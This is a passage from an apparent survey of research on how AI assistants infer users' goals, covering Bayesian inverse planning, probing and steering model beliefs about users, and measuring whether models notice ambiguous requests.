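In the flight task, a program could interpret each choice on its own by checking it against 624 possible users. But a goal often becomes clear only over several actions, as when someone opens the project folder, sorts it by date and selects the oldest files. To interpret such a sequence, an observer has to know what a person with each possible goal would sensibly do next. Cognitive scientists have built Bayesian observers that work this out by planning. Since 2023, researchers have compared these observers with language models, often on scenes that people also judged.

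### How an inverse planner works

An inverse planner makes a plan for every goal the person might have, then favours the goals whose plans fit what the person did. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, use a standard version:

1. List the possible goals and give each a prior probability.
2. For each goal g, find the cheapest route that starts with each action a available in the current state s. Call its cost C_g(s, a).
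3. Turn the costs into probabilities: π(a | s, g) = exp(−β C_g(s, a)) / Σ exp(−β C_g(s, a′)), where the sum runs over all available actions a′. The number β sets how reliably the person picks good actions. At β = 0, every action is equally probable.
4. Update the belief by Bayes' rule, using π for the action the person took, and return to step 2 for the next action.

If the person also speaks, the observer multiplies each goal's probability by the probability that someone following the plan for that goal would say those words. Steps 2 and 3 produce the user model that an assistance game needs, so nobody has to write down in advance how people with each goal behave.

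Suppose Alice is on an open grid and wants one of two trophies. The gold one is 3 squares east of her, and the silver one is 3 squares north of the gold one. She can step in four directions, each step costs 1, and β is 1. A step in a wrong direction adds 2 to the cost, because she has to make up for it later. If she wants gold, only east is a good first step, and its probability is 1 / (1 + 3e⁻²) = 0.71. If she wants silver, east and north are equally good, so the probability of east is 1 / (2 + 2e⁻²) = 0.44. With equal priors, three steps change the observer's belief as follows:

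| Alice's step | Probability if she wants gold | Probability if she wants silver | Belief in gold afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| East | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| North | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.36 |

The step north outweighs both steps east because it makes sense only if Alice is heading for silver. Gold is still closer, 2 steps away compared with 3 for silver, so a rule that picks the nearest trophy would choose the less likely goal. If Alice then asks someone to hold a door, the probability that she is heading for silver rises from 0.64 to 0.84, assuming that 30% of people heading for silver would ask this but only 10% of those heading for gold.

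The result depends on the observer's assumptions. If β is 2, the observer considers Alice less likely to make a mistake, and its belief in gold after three steps is 0.12 instead of 0.36. NIPE's prior makes a goal twice as probable if it is half as far away. Using that prior with the original β would raise the belief in gold to 0.53, making gold slightly more likely than not.

### Game-show scenes described in words

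Ying and colleagues wrote 18 descriptions of a game show in which a player tries to reach one of three trophies, usually by collecting keys and opening doors. Forty-six people rated how likely each trophy was to be the player's goal, on a scale from 1 to 7. Their model, NIPE, uses GPT-3.5 to translate each description into code, and an inverse planner then calculates the probability of each goal. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also rated the trophies directly, with the same instructions as the people. NIPE's answers correlated with the average human ratings at 0.93, compared with 0.66 for GPT-4 and 0.10 for GPT-3.5.

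GPT-4 did well on the simpler scenes but not when the game had a strange rule. In one set of scenes, a key opened only doors of a different colour. If gold and silver are behind a green door and bronze is behind a red one, a player who picks up a red key probably wants gold or silver. GPT-4's ratings on this set barely correlated with people's, and GPT-3.5's correlated negatively, as though it had matched keys to doors of the same colour.

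In another scene, silver was 3 steps south of Alice and bronze was 5, and she walked 4 steps south. People and NIPE favoured bronze, since someone who wanted silver would have stopped after 3 steps. Both language models favoured silver, which suggests that they relied on distance.

After a filter removed invalid code, GPT-3.5's translations were good enough for NIPE to match people closely, so GPT-3.5 could extract the important facts from a description. But NIPE's program did both the planning and the updating, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two GPT-3.5 was unable to do. Ying and colleagues also used only a simple prompt, and they suggest that asking for step-by-step reasoning might give different results.

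Correlation is a limited measure for an assistant because it ignores how extreme the probabilities are. If there are two goals and a model's probabilities are always halfway between people's and 0.5, its correlation with people is perfect, but it reports 0.65 where people report 0.8. In the project-folder example with backups turned on, the assistant should delete the files only if it thinks the probability that the user wants them deleted is above 0.67, so a model that reports 0.65 would make the wrong choice.

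### Adding instructions, and acting on the result

Someone who says "Can you pass me the blue key?" reveals part of a plan. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) describes an observer that uses such requests. For each possible goal, it plans what a person and a robot would do together and selects the steps worth mentioning. GPT-3 then estimates how probable the person's words are as a description of those steps. The observer's estimates of which of four gems the team wanted correlated with people's judgements at 0.96. It also identified the goal sooner when it had instructions as well as actions.

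The observer only watched, but Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) gave a similar system, CLIPS, the robot's role in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*. CLIPS updates its belief about the person's goal from their actions and words, then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across the possible goals. It doesn't treat its own behaviour as evidence. Otherwise it might infer from having stood still so far that the person wanted a gem that required no help. Ortega and colleagues took a similar precaution to stop networks from treating their own guesses as evidence.

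Zhi-Xuan and colleagues chose versions of the language model without chat training because those versions gave less extreme probabilities. This choice fits the worry that post-training makes a model's probabilities less accurate.

The researchers tested CLIPS on 30 problems with four gems and recruited 100 people to judge the same scenes. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, received the same rules as the people, plus the last frame of each animation. The last column of the table shows what share of each one's chosen ways of helping were among the best.

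| Observer | Probability given to the true goal | Correlation with people's goal judgements | Share of chosen help that was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.67 | – | 0.83 |
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| CLIPS, words only | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| CLIPS, actions only | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.39 |

A random guess would give the true goal a probability of 0.25, so GPT-4V did little better than chance. It also did worse than the version of CLIPS that ignored the person's actions. However, CLIPS received an exact description of the grid in code, while GPT-4V had to read a picture, so some of GPT-4V's errors may have come from misreading the picture rather than misjudging the person's goal.

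The table also shows that an assistant can help well without being sure of the goal. CLIPS gave the true gem an average probability of 0.74, but 97% of the help it chose was right, because the same key or door can be useful for several gems. In tests with a simulated person, the other assistants needed 1.26 to 1.68 times as many steps as CLIPS to finish. Assistants that took each request literally were among the slower. On household tasks such as setting a table, CLIPS gave the true goal a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 from words alone and 0.25 from actions alone.

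### Separating knowledge from combination

*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) tested the steps of the inference separately. In its task, Bob walks through a series of rooms towards a Chinese, Mexican or Japanese restaurant. Restaurants are nearly always open, but Bob can't be sure until he sees them. In one scene, he passes the Chinese restaurant, sees that the Japanese one is closed, then turns back and eats Chinese food. The best explanation is that he likes Japanese food most and Chinese food second.

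In a method called LAIP, a language model estimates how probable each possible move is under each hypothesis about a person's tastes, and a program applies Bayes' rule. LAIP was tested with 20 hypotheses that GPT-4o had written about Bob's tastes. When the Japanese restaurant was closed, LAIP gave the best explanation a probability of 48.4%, while GPT-4o gave it 1.2% when answering directly. When the restaurant was open and Bob turned back anyway, LAIP lowered that explanation's probability to 0.3%.

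Gelpí and colleagues then compared five procedures on ten scenes. In the second, the language model received the prior and the probabilities of the moves, and did the Bayesian calculation itself. In the third, it followed all the steps of LAIP in a single reply. The last two did not give it LAIP's steps, and one only told it to think step by step. The table shows how closely the beliefs each procedure produced correlated with those of an exact Bayesian observer.

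| Model | Program combines | Model combines | All steps in one reply | "Think step by step" | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.61 | −0.03 | −0.10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.13 | −0.09 | −0.10 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | −0.02 | 0.17 | −0.21 | −0.15 |

GPT-4o had the knowledge it needed and could combine it correctly, but did badly only when it wasn't told which steps to take. A general instruction to reason was not enough, but describing the steps raised the correlation from 0.26 to 0.80, even without separate calls or a program.

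GPT-3.5 estimated the probabilities of Bob's moves less accurately, so its beliefs were well short of the exact answer even when a program combined those probabilities. When it combined them itself, its beliefs were unrelated to the exact answer. The hybrid's success therefore points to gaps in both knowledge and calculation in a weaker model, but in GPT-4o it mostly points to a failure to use a method the model could carry out.

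People did not judge these ten scenes, and the exact observer relies on assumptions, such as a 95% chance that a restaurant is open. Gelpí and colleagues argue that LAIP probably matches people too, because similar Bayesian observers matched them in earlier studies.

A less controlled example shows why the steps help. Carol is planning a surprise party for her colleague Alice and tries to infer Alice's favourite food from four lunches. Alice, simulated by a language model, likes Thai and Indian food, but she gets to eat what she likes only once. On one day she is ill, and on another she eats a burger in a small town with little except fast food. People with almost any taste would eat a burger there, so it has nearly the same probability under every hypothesis and should hardly change Carol's belief. LAIP assigned Thai and Indian food a combined probability of 0.37. The direct answer assigned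 them 0.05 and favoured comfort food, cheap filling meals and home cooking, which together received most of the probability. An assistant that makes this mistake would treat choices forced by circumstances as evidence of what the user prefers.

### When nobody lists the goals

Most of these systems need a person to describe the situation in a form they can use. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) tried to remove that requirement in *AutoToM*. Their system answers questions about what a person in a story wants or believes. GPT-4o extracts the events, proposes a few possible goals or beliefs, and estimates the probabilities that the system then combines using Bayes' rule.

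AutoToM also selects how much of the story to use. It starts with the last event and as few hidden quantities as possible. If the answer is too uncertain, it adds another quantity, such as the person's goal, or goes back to an earlier event. It scores each version as −H − αn, where H is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the answer, n is the number of hidden quantities, and α is the penalty for each one. In one story, a monkey damages a florist's roses without her knowledge, and the question is whether she still thinks they are fresh. The first version gave each answer a probability of 0.5, for a score of −0.693 − 0.04 = −0.733. AutoToM then added her goal and her action. She was arranging the roses for a customer, which suggests she thought they were fresh.

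Across five sets of questions, AutoToM was right 80.9% of the time, while GPT-4o on its own was right 63.4% of the time. The size of the advantage varied a great deal:

- On MMToM-QA, which has long descriptions of people looking for objects in an apartment, AutoToM scored 75.5% and GPT-4o 44.0%.
- On BigToM, which has short stories like the one about the roses, AutoToM scored 86.9%, GPT-4o 82.4% and Gemini 2.0 Pro 86.3%.

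AutoToM and the GPT-4o baseline used the same language model, so the gain came from the method. But AutoToM called GPT-4o many more times, and the extra computation may account for part of the gain. The near tie on short stories suggests that strong models could already draw simple inferences about people in 2025, and that AutoToM's structure helped most when there was a lot to keep track of.

AutoToM's scoring rule could cause trouble in an assistant because it favours versions of the calculation that give a confident answer, even when the evidence leaves two goals equally likely. An assistant should report such a tie, since it may be a reason to ask the user. The system can also go wrong earlier, because GPT-4o sometimes proposes irrelevant hypotheses or misjudges probabilities when several hypotheses are similar.

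On 300 of MMToM-QA's questions about goals, Gelpí and colleagues report that people scored 74.0%, LAIP with GPT-4 scored 67.5%, and GPT-4 alone scored 34.0%. When the beliefs of the person in the scenario had changed during the search, GPT-4 alone was right 2.7% of the time, which suggests a systematic error and not just guessing. LAIP scored 80.4% on those questions, compared with 65.0% for people, but when the person's belief was false, LAIP scored 46.6% and people scored 76.7%.

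### A robot partner with a hidden goal

In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) tested a more recent model, GPT-5.4 nano, on a task with real people. A person and a robot take turns placing coloured pieces to build one structure. Each sees a different flat picture of how the structure should look from their side, and the finished structure has to match both.

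The language model predicts what the person would do under each picture they might have, then compares these predictions with what the person did to get a probability for each picture. The paper describes a conventional program only for checking that pieces fit and have support, so the language model may be doing the Bayesian step as well. If so, this method is closer to the version of LAIP in which the model combined the probabilities itself.

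The robot's average belief in the correct picture started at 0.25 and rose after each of two updates. The robot and its partner needed an average of 5.2 steps when the system used this belief and 6.4 when it didn't. The average trust rating was also slightly higher with the belief, at 84.9 compared with 81.1. But the only participants were five graduate students, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

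The third robot in the experiment shows that success with a simulated partner may not carry over to people. It learned its policy through reinforcement learning, with two copies practising together. In simulation, such a pair finished all ten games in an average of 5 steps. When people replaced one copy, four out of five gave up in frustration.

### What the Bayesian observer's advantage depends on

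These tasks suit inverse planning because there are few possible goals and people's actions follow fairly directly from them. CLIPS checks every possible goal, and the CLIPS paper acknowledges that this becomes impractical as the number of goals, plans and possible instructions grows.

The planner also benefits from having an accurate model of how the person chooses actions. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) treats a Bayesian observer as an approximate upper limit for trained networks because the observer is given the fact that the simulated people take nearly the shortest route, while the networks have to learn it from examples. CLIPS had a similar advantage when it helped a simulated person who followed the kind of joint plan it was built to assume.

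Inverse planning can also help train models. *MindZero* (2026) describes training a model to infer goals, using a reward calculated from a planner's probabilities for people's actions. Qiu and colleagues similarly trained models on a Bayesian assistant's guesses. If *MindZero*'s model learns to infer goals without the planner, planning will have been useful in training but unnecessary afterwards, as the search was in Minecraft.

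GPT-5.4 nano is the only 2026 model with results here, and Mangalindan and colleagues chose this small model for speed and cost. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, though published in 2026, includes examples from GPT-4o. After seeing 10% of the actions in a block-stacking problem, GPT-4o sometimes identified the right goal, sometimes chose a wrong one, and sometimes rated every goal as equally likely, which can be correct when the actions fit every goal equally well.

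These scores are therefore a poor guide to what the best current models can do. GPT-4o could do most of the inference in one reply when given a description of the steps, and a newer model that reasons at length might well take those steps without being told. If so, a separate program would add little on a problem with 20 listed hypotheses. It might still help when there is a lot of evidence, or when an assistant needs exact probabilities to choose between a safe action and a risky one.

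## Whether a model's belief about the user guides what it does

GPT-4o could judge how probable each of Bob's moves was and still misread his tastes, because it didn't combine those judgements unless someone told it how. A model can also infer something about the user and not make full use of it when it acts. In the flight task, a program that worked from Gemma 2 9B's stated beliefs about the user chose better flights than the model itself did. An assistance game requires the belief to determine the choice. To test whether it does, researchers look for the belief inside the network, change it, and see whether the reply changes too.

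### Reading a belief and changing it

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, often several thousand, called activations, and revises them at every layer. The activations for the last token of a message can carry information about all the text before it.

A linear probe, such as the one Andreas used to identify an author's type, reads a quantity from the activations. For the project folder, a researcher could collect messages from users who want their files deleted and from users who want them archived, run the model on each, and record the activations h at one layer. The researcher then finds weights w and a constant b that make

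p(delete | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

high for the first group and low for the second, and tests the result on new messages. The language model itself doesn't change.

A high score shows that the information is present, but the probe may have found it for the wrong reason. With thousands of numbers and only a hundred messages, some pattern will fit by luck, so researchers also train probes on shuffled labels to measure how well a probe can score by luck alone. A probe may also detect a revealing word, such as "bin", without any inference about the goal. Even if a probe passes these checks, the model's later layers may not use the quantity at all, because they have their own weights, separate from those the researcher fitted for the probe. *ASA* (2026) describes a practical case with agents that call software tools. A probe can detect almost perfectly whether a request needs a tool,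 but the model still doesn't reliably make the call, which has to follow an exact format.

Changing the activations is a better test of whether the model uses the belief. In steering, the researcher adds a direction d to the activations h, so that they become h + m · d, where m sets the strength. The direction can be the probe's weights or the difference between the average activations of the two groups. If adding a direction for "archive" makes the model archive, and adding a random direction of the same size doesn't, the "archive" direction probably affects the choice. In patching, the researcher instead replaces some activations with ones from another run.

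A failed edit is harder to interpret. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-20b walk through a small maze described in text. From the model's activations at the last few tokens of its reasoning, they could predict how settled it was on its next move, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Steering those activations produced the move they wanted only 3.6% of the time, the same rate as steering in a random direction. Editing the text worked much better. When the model gave its eventual move a probability below 0.7, adding one sentence in favour of the runner-up always switched its preference. The failed edits don't prove that the activations had no influence, because how settled a model is differs from which move it prefers, and other edits might have worked.

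Okcu and colleagues also define the belief-action gap, which is the expected value of the best action under the agent's belief minus the expected value of the action it took. In the project-folder example, deleting had an expected loss of 4 and archiving 0.8, so an assistant that deletes has a gap of 3.2. One that archives has a gap of 0, even if the user turns out to have wanted the files deleted. In the maze, the average gap fell from 0.467 to 0.268 when the model reasoned before it moved, although probes located its position less precisely after reasoning. These figures are rough because the values of the moves came from a fitted model that predicted only 45% of new moves made after reasoning.

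### What steering does to a belief

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that the text of a prompt acts as evidence while steering changes the prior. For a concept c, such as a personality the model might adopt, they write

log odds of c = b + γN^(1−α) + a · m

Here b is the model's starting log odds, N is the number of examples in the prompt, and m is the steering strength. The other letters are constants fitted to the model's behaviour. Because steering adds to the log odds, it multiplies the odds. Steering that cuts the odds to a quarter would lower a belief of 0.8 to 0.5, but a belief of 0.99 only to 0.96.

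The equation closely predicted the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B. In the main experiments, the model read up to 128 examples of an assistant answering yes-or-no questions in character, for instance as a narcissist, and then answered a new question. At steering strengths left out of the fit, predicted and actual probabilities correlated at 0.98. The fit needed the exponent 1 − α, which makes later examples count for less. Under Bayes' rule, each independent example of equal strength would add the same amount to the log odds, so the model updated too slowly by that standard. Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages over many prompts, and in some models steering had no clear effect.

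Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, come closer to testing a model's beliefs about the user than work on the personality a model adopts. They compressed what three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters inferred about users, such as their gender and education, into 128 numbers. They could read the inferences from these numbers almost as well as from the models' full activations. Changing the numbers also changed Llama 3.1 8B's answers about a user in 78% of tests, compared with 13% for a random change. The edits were not very precise, since answers about the user's other attributes changed 37% of the time.

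These are mostly facts about who the user is. An assistant also needs to know what the user wants.

### Recognition or critique

Someone who shows a chatbot a birdhouse they built may want congratulations or criticism. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, wrote pairs of messages on 60 such projects. The messages in each pair end in the same words, but before that, the sender is proud of the work in one and asks for blunt comments in the other. Kwon trained a probe on the model's activations just before its reply, using seven of eight pairs of phrasings, and tested it on the eighth. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.48 on this test, no better than chance.

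At its best layer, the probe scored 1.00 in all six models. It scored 0.99 in a seventh, Qwen 2.5 32B, which Kwon probed but did not steer. In Qwen 2.5 3B, accuracy rose from 0.74 at layer 6 to 1.00 at layer 24, as expected if the network infers the sender's wish rather than merely copying it from the wording. The probe scored 0.99 in two models even before post-training, which supports the argument that networks learn to track goals from text prediction alone.

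In those messages, the sender more or less states the wish. Kwon also tried messages that only hint at it, by mentioning a birthday present for the sender's mother or a piece for a portfolio. The probe scored between 0.87 and 0.95 on these in the six models, though counting words now scored 0.65. To check whether the probe was only detecting a warm tone, Kwon trained it on warm messages and tested it on neutral ones. The scores were lower, at 0.83 in the smallest Qwen model and 0.63 in Llama 3.1 8B, but they showed that the probe had learned something beyond warmth.

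The replies did not always match what the probe detected. Kwon counted a reply as honouring the wish for recognition if it gave no feedback. The table shows how often each model gave no feedback by default and when he steered it towards recognition.

| Model | Default | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.82 | 0.90 |
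| Mistral 7B | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.93 | 0.96 |

The gap is clear in the first three models. The other three already honoured the wish most of the time, and steering made little difference.

The sender's wish affected the default replies of even the first three, but not as much as it should have. They offered feedback to 35–43% of senders who wanted recognition and to 68–80% of those who asked for criticism.

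How much a model's belief about the user should have guided its response is also debatable. An assistant that is 90% sure somebody wants recognition might still offer a few notes, if the offer would barely bother a proud builder and would help the occasional person who wanted them. Kwon accepts that withholding feedback isn't always right. His strongest evidence that the models fell short is that a plain instruction stating the sender's wish raised the smallest Qwen model's score from 0.65 to 0.93. When he told it only to consider what the person was looking for, the score fell to 0.45, apparently because the vaguer instruction prompted it to offer more help.

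How to interpret the steering result depends on what the direction represents. When Kwon steered the first two Qwen models towards recognition, they also mostly stopped giving feedback to people who had asked for it (from 0.77 to 0.07 in one and from 0.80 to 0.12 in the other). Steering could do this by overwriting a belief about the sender or by suppressing feedback directly. Kwon favours the first explanation because the direction is nearly perpendicular to the one that separates replies with feedback from replies without it. He also compared the learned direction with 48 random ones on two models, and none had as large an effect, but the difference was small. On a scale that counts changes over 24 messages, the learned direction scored 14 and 16, and the largest random effects were 13 and 15.

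Kwon also tested whether a probe could read from the models whether a user with a problem wants support or solutions. The probe scored between 0.71 and 0.86. But in the two models for which he reports the comparison, steering with random directions changed the replies about as much as steering with the learned direction. He therefore treats the steering as a failure and claims only that the models represent which of the two the user wants.

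This is a preprint by a single author, who used artificial messages and open models of at most 32 billion parameters, all much weaker than the leading models of 2026. The probe results are consistent enough to take seriously. The gap is less certain to appear in other models, since half of the models he steered barely had one.

### From belief to recommendation in the flight task

Flights offer a cleaner test because the right belief and the right choice are both known. Tsvilodub and colleagues used three versions of Gemma 2 9B from the flight experiments: the untrained model, one trained on users' true choices, and one trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses. They set four requirements, each more demanding than the last:

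1. The model acts as a Bayesian would.
2. It represents the beliefs that Bayes' rule prescribes.
3. It acts on those beliefs.
4. It computes its choice from them in the right way.

For the first, they measured how often each model recommended the same flight as the Bayesian Assistant. The model trained on guesses agreed 84% of the time and the model trained on true choices 69%, while the untrained model was near the chance level of 33%. When the model trained on guesses got a recommendation wrong, it gave the Assistant's second choice an average probability of 52% and the Assistant's last choice 17%, compared with 48% and 26% for the model trained on true choices. This stronger preference for the second choice over the last suggests that the model trained on guesses had learned something about how good each flight was for the user.

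For the second, the researchers used linear probes to estimate the Assistant's belief about how much the user cared about price, duration, stops and departure time. The probes' error, measured by KL divergence, was 0.25 for the model trained on guesses and 0.40 for the one trained on true choices. On the untrained model, the probes did no better than assuming every preference was equally likely. They may have missed something, though, because that model's answers to questions about the user had shown some knowledge, and a linear probe can find only what a weighted sum of the model's activations can express.

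For the third, Tsvilodub and colleagues injected a new belief. To make a model "believe" that the user strongly prefers, say, short flights, they averaged its activations across 500 examples in which the Assistant was most confident of that preference. They then mixed this average in equal parts with the model's activations at 33 tokens and eight layers. Given the same belief, the Assistant would change its recommendation in some cases and keep it in others. A model's score is the average of its accuracies on these two kinds of case, so a model that never changes its recommendation scores 0.5.

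The model trained on guesses scored 0.77, and injecting a random vector of the same size hardly affected it. The injection worked best around the layers where the belief first became readable. A probe could still read the belief in higher layers, but changing it there had no effect, presumably because the model had already used it.

The model trained on true choices scored 0.52, so its recommendations did not seem to depend on the belief the probe found. However, the researchers picked the layers and tokens that worked best for the other model, and this one might represent its belief elsewhere. The method also worked less well on other models trained on guesses, with some effect in Llama 3.1 8B and almost none in Qwen 2.5 7B.

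To test the fourth requirement, the researchers used an ordinary program to calculate the best flight from the belief about the user that probes had extracted from the model. If a model already makes full use of its belief, the program's choices should be no better than the model's own.

| Gemma 2 9B trained on | Model chooses | Program chooses from the decoded belief |
|---|---|---|
| True choices | 0.69 | 0.78 |
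| Bayesian Assistant's guesses | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The program raised agreement with the Assistant by 0.09 for the model trained on true choices and by 0.02 for the model trained on guesses. So the model trained on guesses was already choosing about as well as its decoded belief allowed, and most of its remaining errors came from that belief. The contrast was similar in Llama 3.1 8B (0.10 and 0.03), but there was no such contrast in Qwen 2.5 7B, where the program added 0.06 and 0.07.

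The researchers also swapped beliefs between the two trained versions of Gemma and repeated the injection test. The score of the model trained on true choices rose from 0.52 to 0.61 when it received beliefs from the model trained on guesses, whose own score fell from 0.77 to 0.61 when it received beliefs in return. Better beliefs helped but didn't raise the score to 0.77, so the two models probably also differ in how they turn a belief into a choice. Alternatively, the transfer may have lost some information, since each model had learned its own way of storing beliefs.

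Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that the model trained on guesses meets the first two requirements and partly meets the others. The model trained on true choices meets only the first two, and the untrained model meets none. The untrained model's result matters for the argument from text prediction because only that model resembles an ordinary chat assistant.

### One belief behind sixteen answers

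Most leading models can be probed or steered only by the companies that make them. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) avoids this problem by studying only the models' answers. If a model has a belief about some unknown fact, its answers to different questions about that fact should be consistent, and one number should be enough to predict them.

They tested this in three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. Each area had 500 cases, and for each case they gave nine models 16 separate prompts. In three of the prompts they asked how likely something was, such as a player being the werewolf, and in the other 13 they asked for a decision, such as whether to vote that player out.

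They then assumed that each case has a hidden belief z between 0 and 1, and that for each yes-or-no decision j,

log odds of "yes" = α_j + β_j × log odds of z, with β_j above 0.

A stronger belief must therefore always make "yes" more likely. The researchers estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of answers correctly between 80% and 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less coherent. Asking once for a probability was also a good way to measure the belief, and in the best models it gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together.

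The stakes varied between decisions. In some prompts, failing to act on a true fact was r times as bad as acting on a false one, so the model should have acted whenever its belief in the fact was above 1 / (r + 1). The choice between deleting and archiving the project files follows the same logic, and Smolin and Wilder included a case with nearly the same stakes, r = 19. They also presented the same stakes both as a bet and as a stated threshold. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the correct thresholds and hardly changed with the presentation, while weaker models often bet only at higher probabilities.

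This is the best evidence here that strong models can act on a belief and take the stakes into account. But every belief was about a fact of the world, not about what the user wanted. The prompts also included which fact mattered and, in most of the decisions, the consequences of a mistake. Someone who types "clean up the project folder" provides neither, so the assistant has to notice that there are two possible goals, judge how likely each is, and work out that a wrong deletion would be the worse mistake.

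Coherent answers don't show that a belief is correct either. In a game of Werewolf, a model can identify the wrong player as the werewolf with high confidence and still give consistent answers.

### In what sense a model keeps a belief

The assistant in an assistance game can forget the conversation and carry only its belief forward. Language models don't seem to work this way. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested the model trained on guesses by blocking parts of its attention. Its agreement with the Bayesian Assistant fell from 0.84 to 0.68 when it could only look back at all the earlier choices at once, and to 0.56 when it could only pass information from one round to the next. The difference suggests that the model mostly works out its belief afresh from the whole conversation. In principle, this doesn't affect an assistant's behaviour, because Bayes' rule gives the same belief either way.

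A belief that changes between runs is a bigger problem. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, and had the model give a probability more than once after each line of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities came from differences in the reasoning. The evidence was identical every time, so an ideal Bayesian would have reached the same probability. In the project folder, the same request could lead to a belief of 0.9 in one run and 0.6 in another, and to a different action, even if the model used its belief perfectly both times.

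Some models can fairly be said to keep a belief about the user, if this means that the information is present and influences the reply. Kwon's results support this even for small models. The evidence is split on the stronger claim that an assistant chooses as an assistance game would require. In the flight experiments, a belief about the user's preferences guided the choice, but mainly in one model that had been trained on that task. Smolin and Wilder found that beliefs and stakes guided decisions in strong general models, but only for beliefs about facts.

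The flight results are also relevant to developers deciding whether a separate program should make the choice. Such a program would have added almost nothing to the version of Gemma trained on a Bayesian's guesses, but it would have helped the version trained on correct answers considerably more. Training on correct answers is the more usual way to fine-tune a model.

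## Whether language models can tell that a request is ambiguous

To notice that "clean up the project folder" fits two goals, and to do something about it, an assistant needs three separate abilities:

1. Having both readings available, so that the assistant could list "delete the old files" and "archive them" as things the user might mean.
2. Judging that the request leaves both open.
3. Saying so, either by asking which one the user wants or by stating the reading it has chosen.

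"Call me a taxi" can be read in two ways, but people don't find it unclear. An assistant can also judge that a request to delete files is unclear and still delete them without saying so.

Researchers have tested language models on ambiguity for years. AmbigQA (2020), which supplied the trivia questions that Krasheninnikov and colleagues used to train GPT-3, found that more than half of the questions in a well-known collection had several plausible answers. For example, the answer to "Who played Annie?" depends on which film the person has in mind. AmbiEnt (2023) tested whether models notice that what follows from a sentence can depend on how one reads it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) explains that models from the time of these earlier tests often struggled with ambiguity.

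### Measuring judgement and behaviour

A model can tell the user about an ambiguity without asking a question, for example by writing "I'll archive the old files, since you can still get them back." Questions are the easiest thing to count, but counting only them misses such replies. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) therefore sorts research agents' replies into those that ask a question, those that state an assumption and carry on, and those that show no sign that the agent noticed the ambiguity.

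Researchers can measure a model's judgement of ambiguity directly by asking it how probable each reading of a request is. The entropy of these probabilities, −Σ p log p, expresses the model's uncertainty as a single number. It is 0 when the model is certain of one reading, 0.50 nats when it gives two readings probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and 0.69 nats when it considers two readings equally likely.

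Another method is to sample interpretations. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, have a language model interpret a conversation several times. For each interpretation k, it also estimates a probability distribution p_k over the agent's next action. If p̄ is the average of these distributions and H is entropy, then

H(p̄) = [H(p̄) − average of H(p_k)] + average of H(p_k).

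The part in brackets measures how much the interpretations differ on what to do, which the user can settle. The last term is the uncertainty that remains once the goal is fixed, and the agent can reduce it by looking things up.

Suppose the model interprets the project-folder request five times, and gets "delete" four times and "archive" once. If each reading leaves no doubt about the action, all 0.50 nats of entropy come from disagreement about the goal. Suppose instead that all five interpretations are "delete the old files", but the agent doesn't know which of two folders contains them. The entropy is 0.69 nats, and none of it comes from disagreement about the goal. Li and colleagues' system asks the user when the disagreement exceeds 0.25. Otherwise, it looks for more information when the remaining entropy exceeds 0.20, and acts when neither exceeds its limit. It would ask the user in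 the first case and inspect the folders in the second.

A goal with a probability of 0.05 would be absent from about 77% of sets of five samples, which matters if acting on the wrong goal would do serious harm.

A model's probabilities are calibrated if they match how often it is right. Suppose an assistant interprets 100 requests. It gives its interpretation a probability of 0.9 in 60 cases and is right in 45 of them, or 75%. It gives a probability of 0.6 in the other 40 and is right in 24, or 60%. The gaps between probability and accuracy are 0.15 and 0. Weighting each gap by its share of the requests gives an expected calibration error of 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

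Calibration alone isn't enough for an assistant to decide when to ask. This assistant was right 69 times in 100, so if it had reported a confidence of 0.69 for every request, its calibration error would have been 0, but its confidence wouldn't have helped identify the 31 mistakes. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

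### Recognising ambiguous trivia questions

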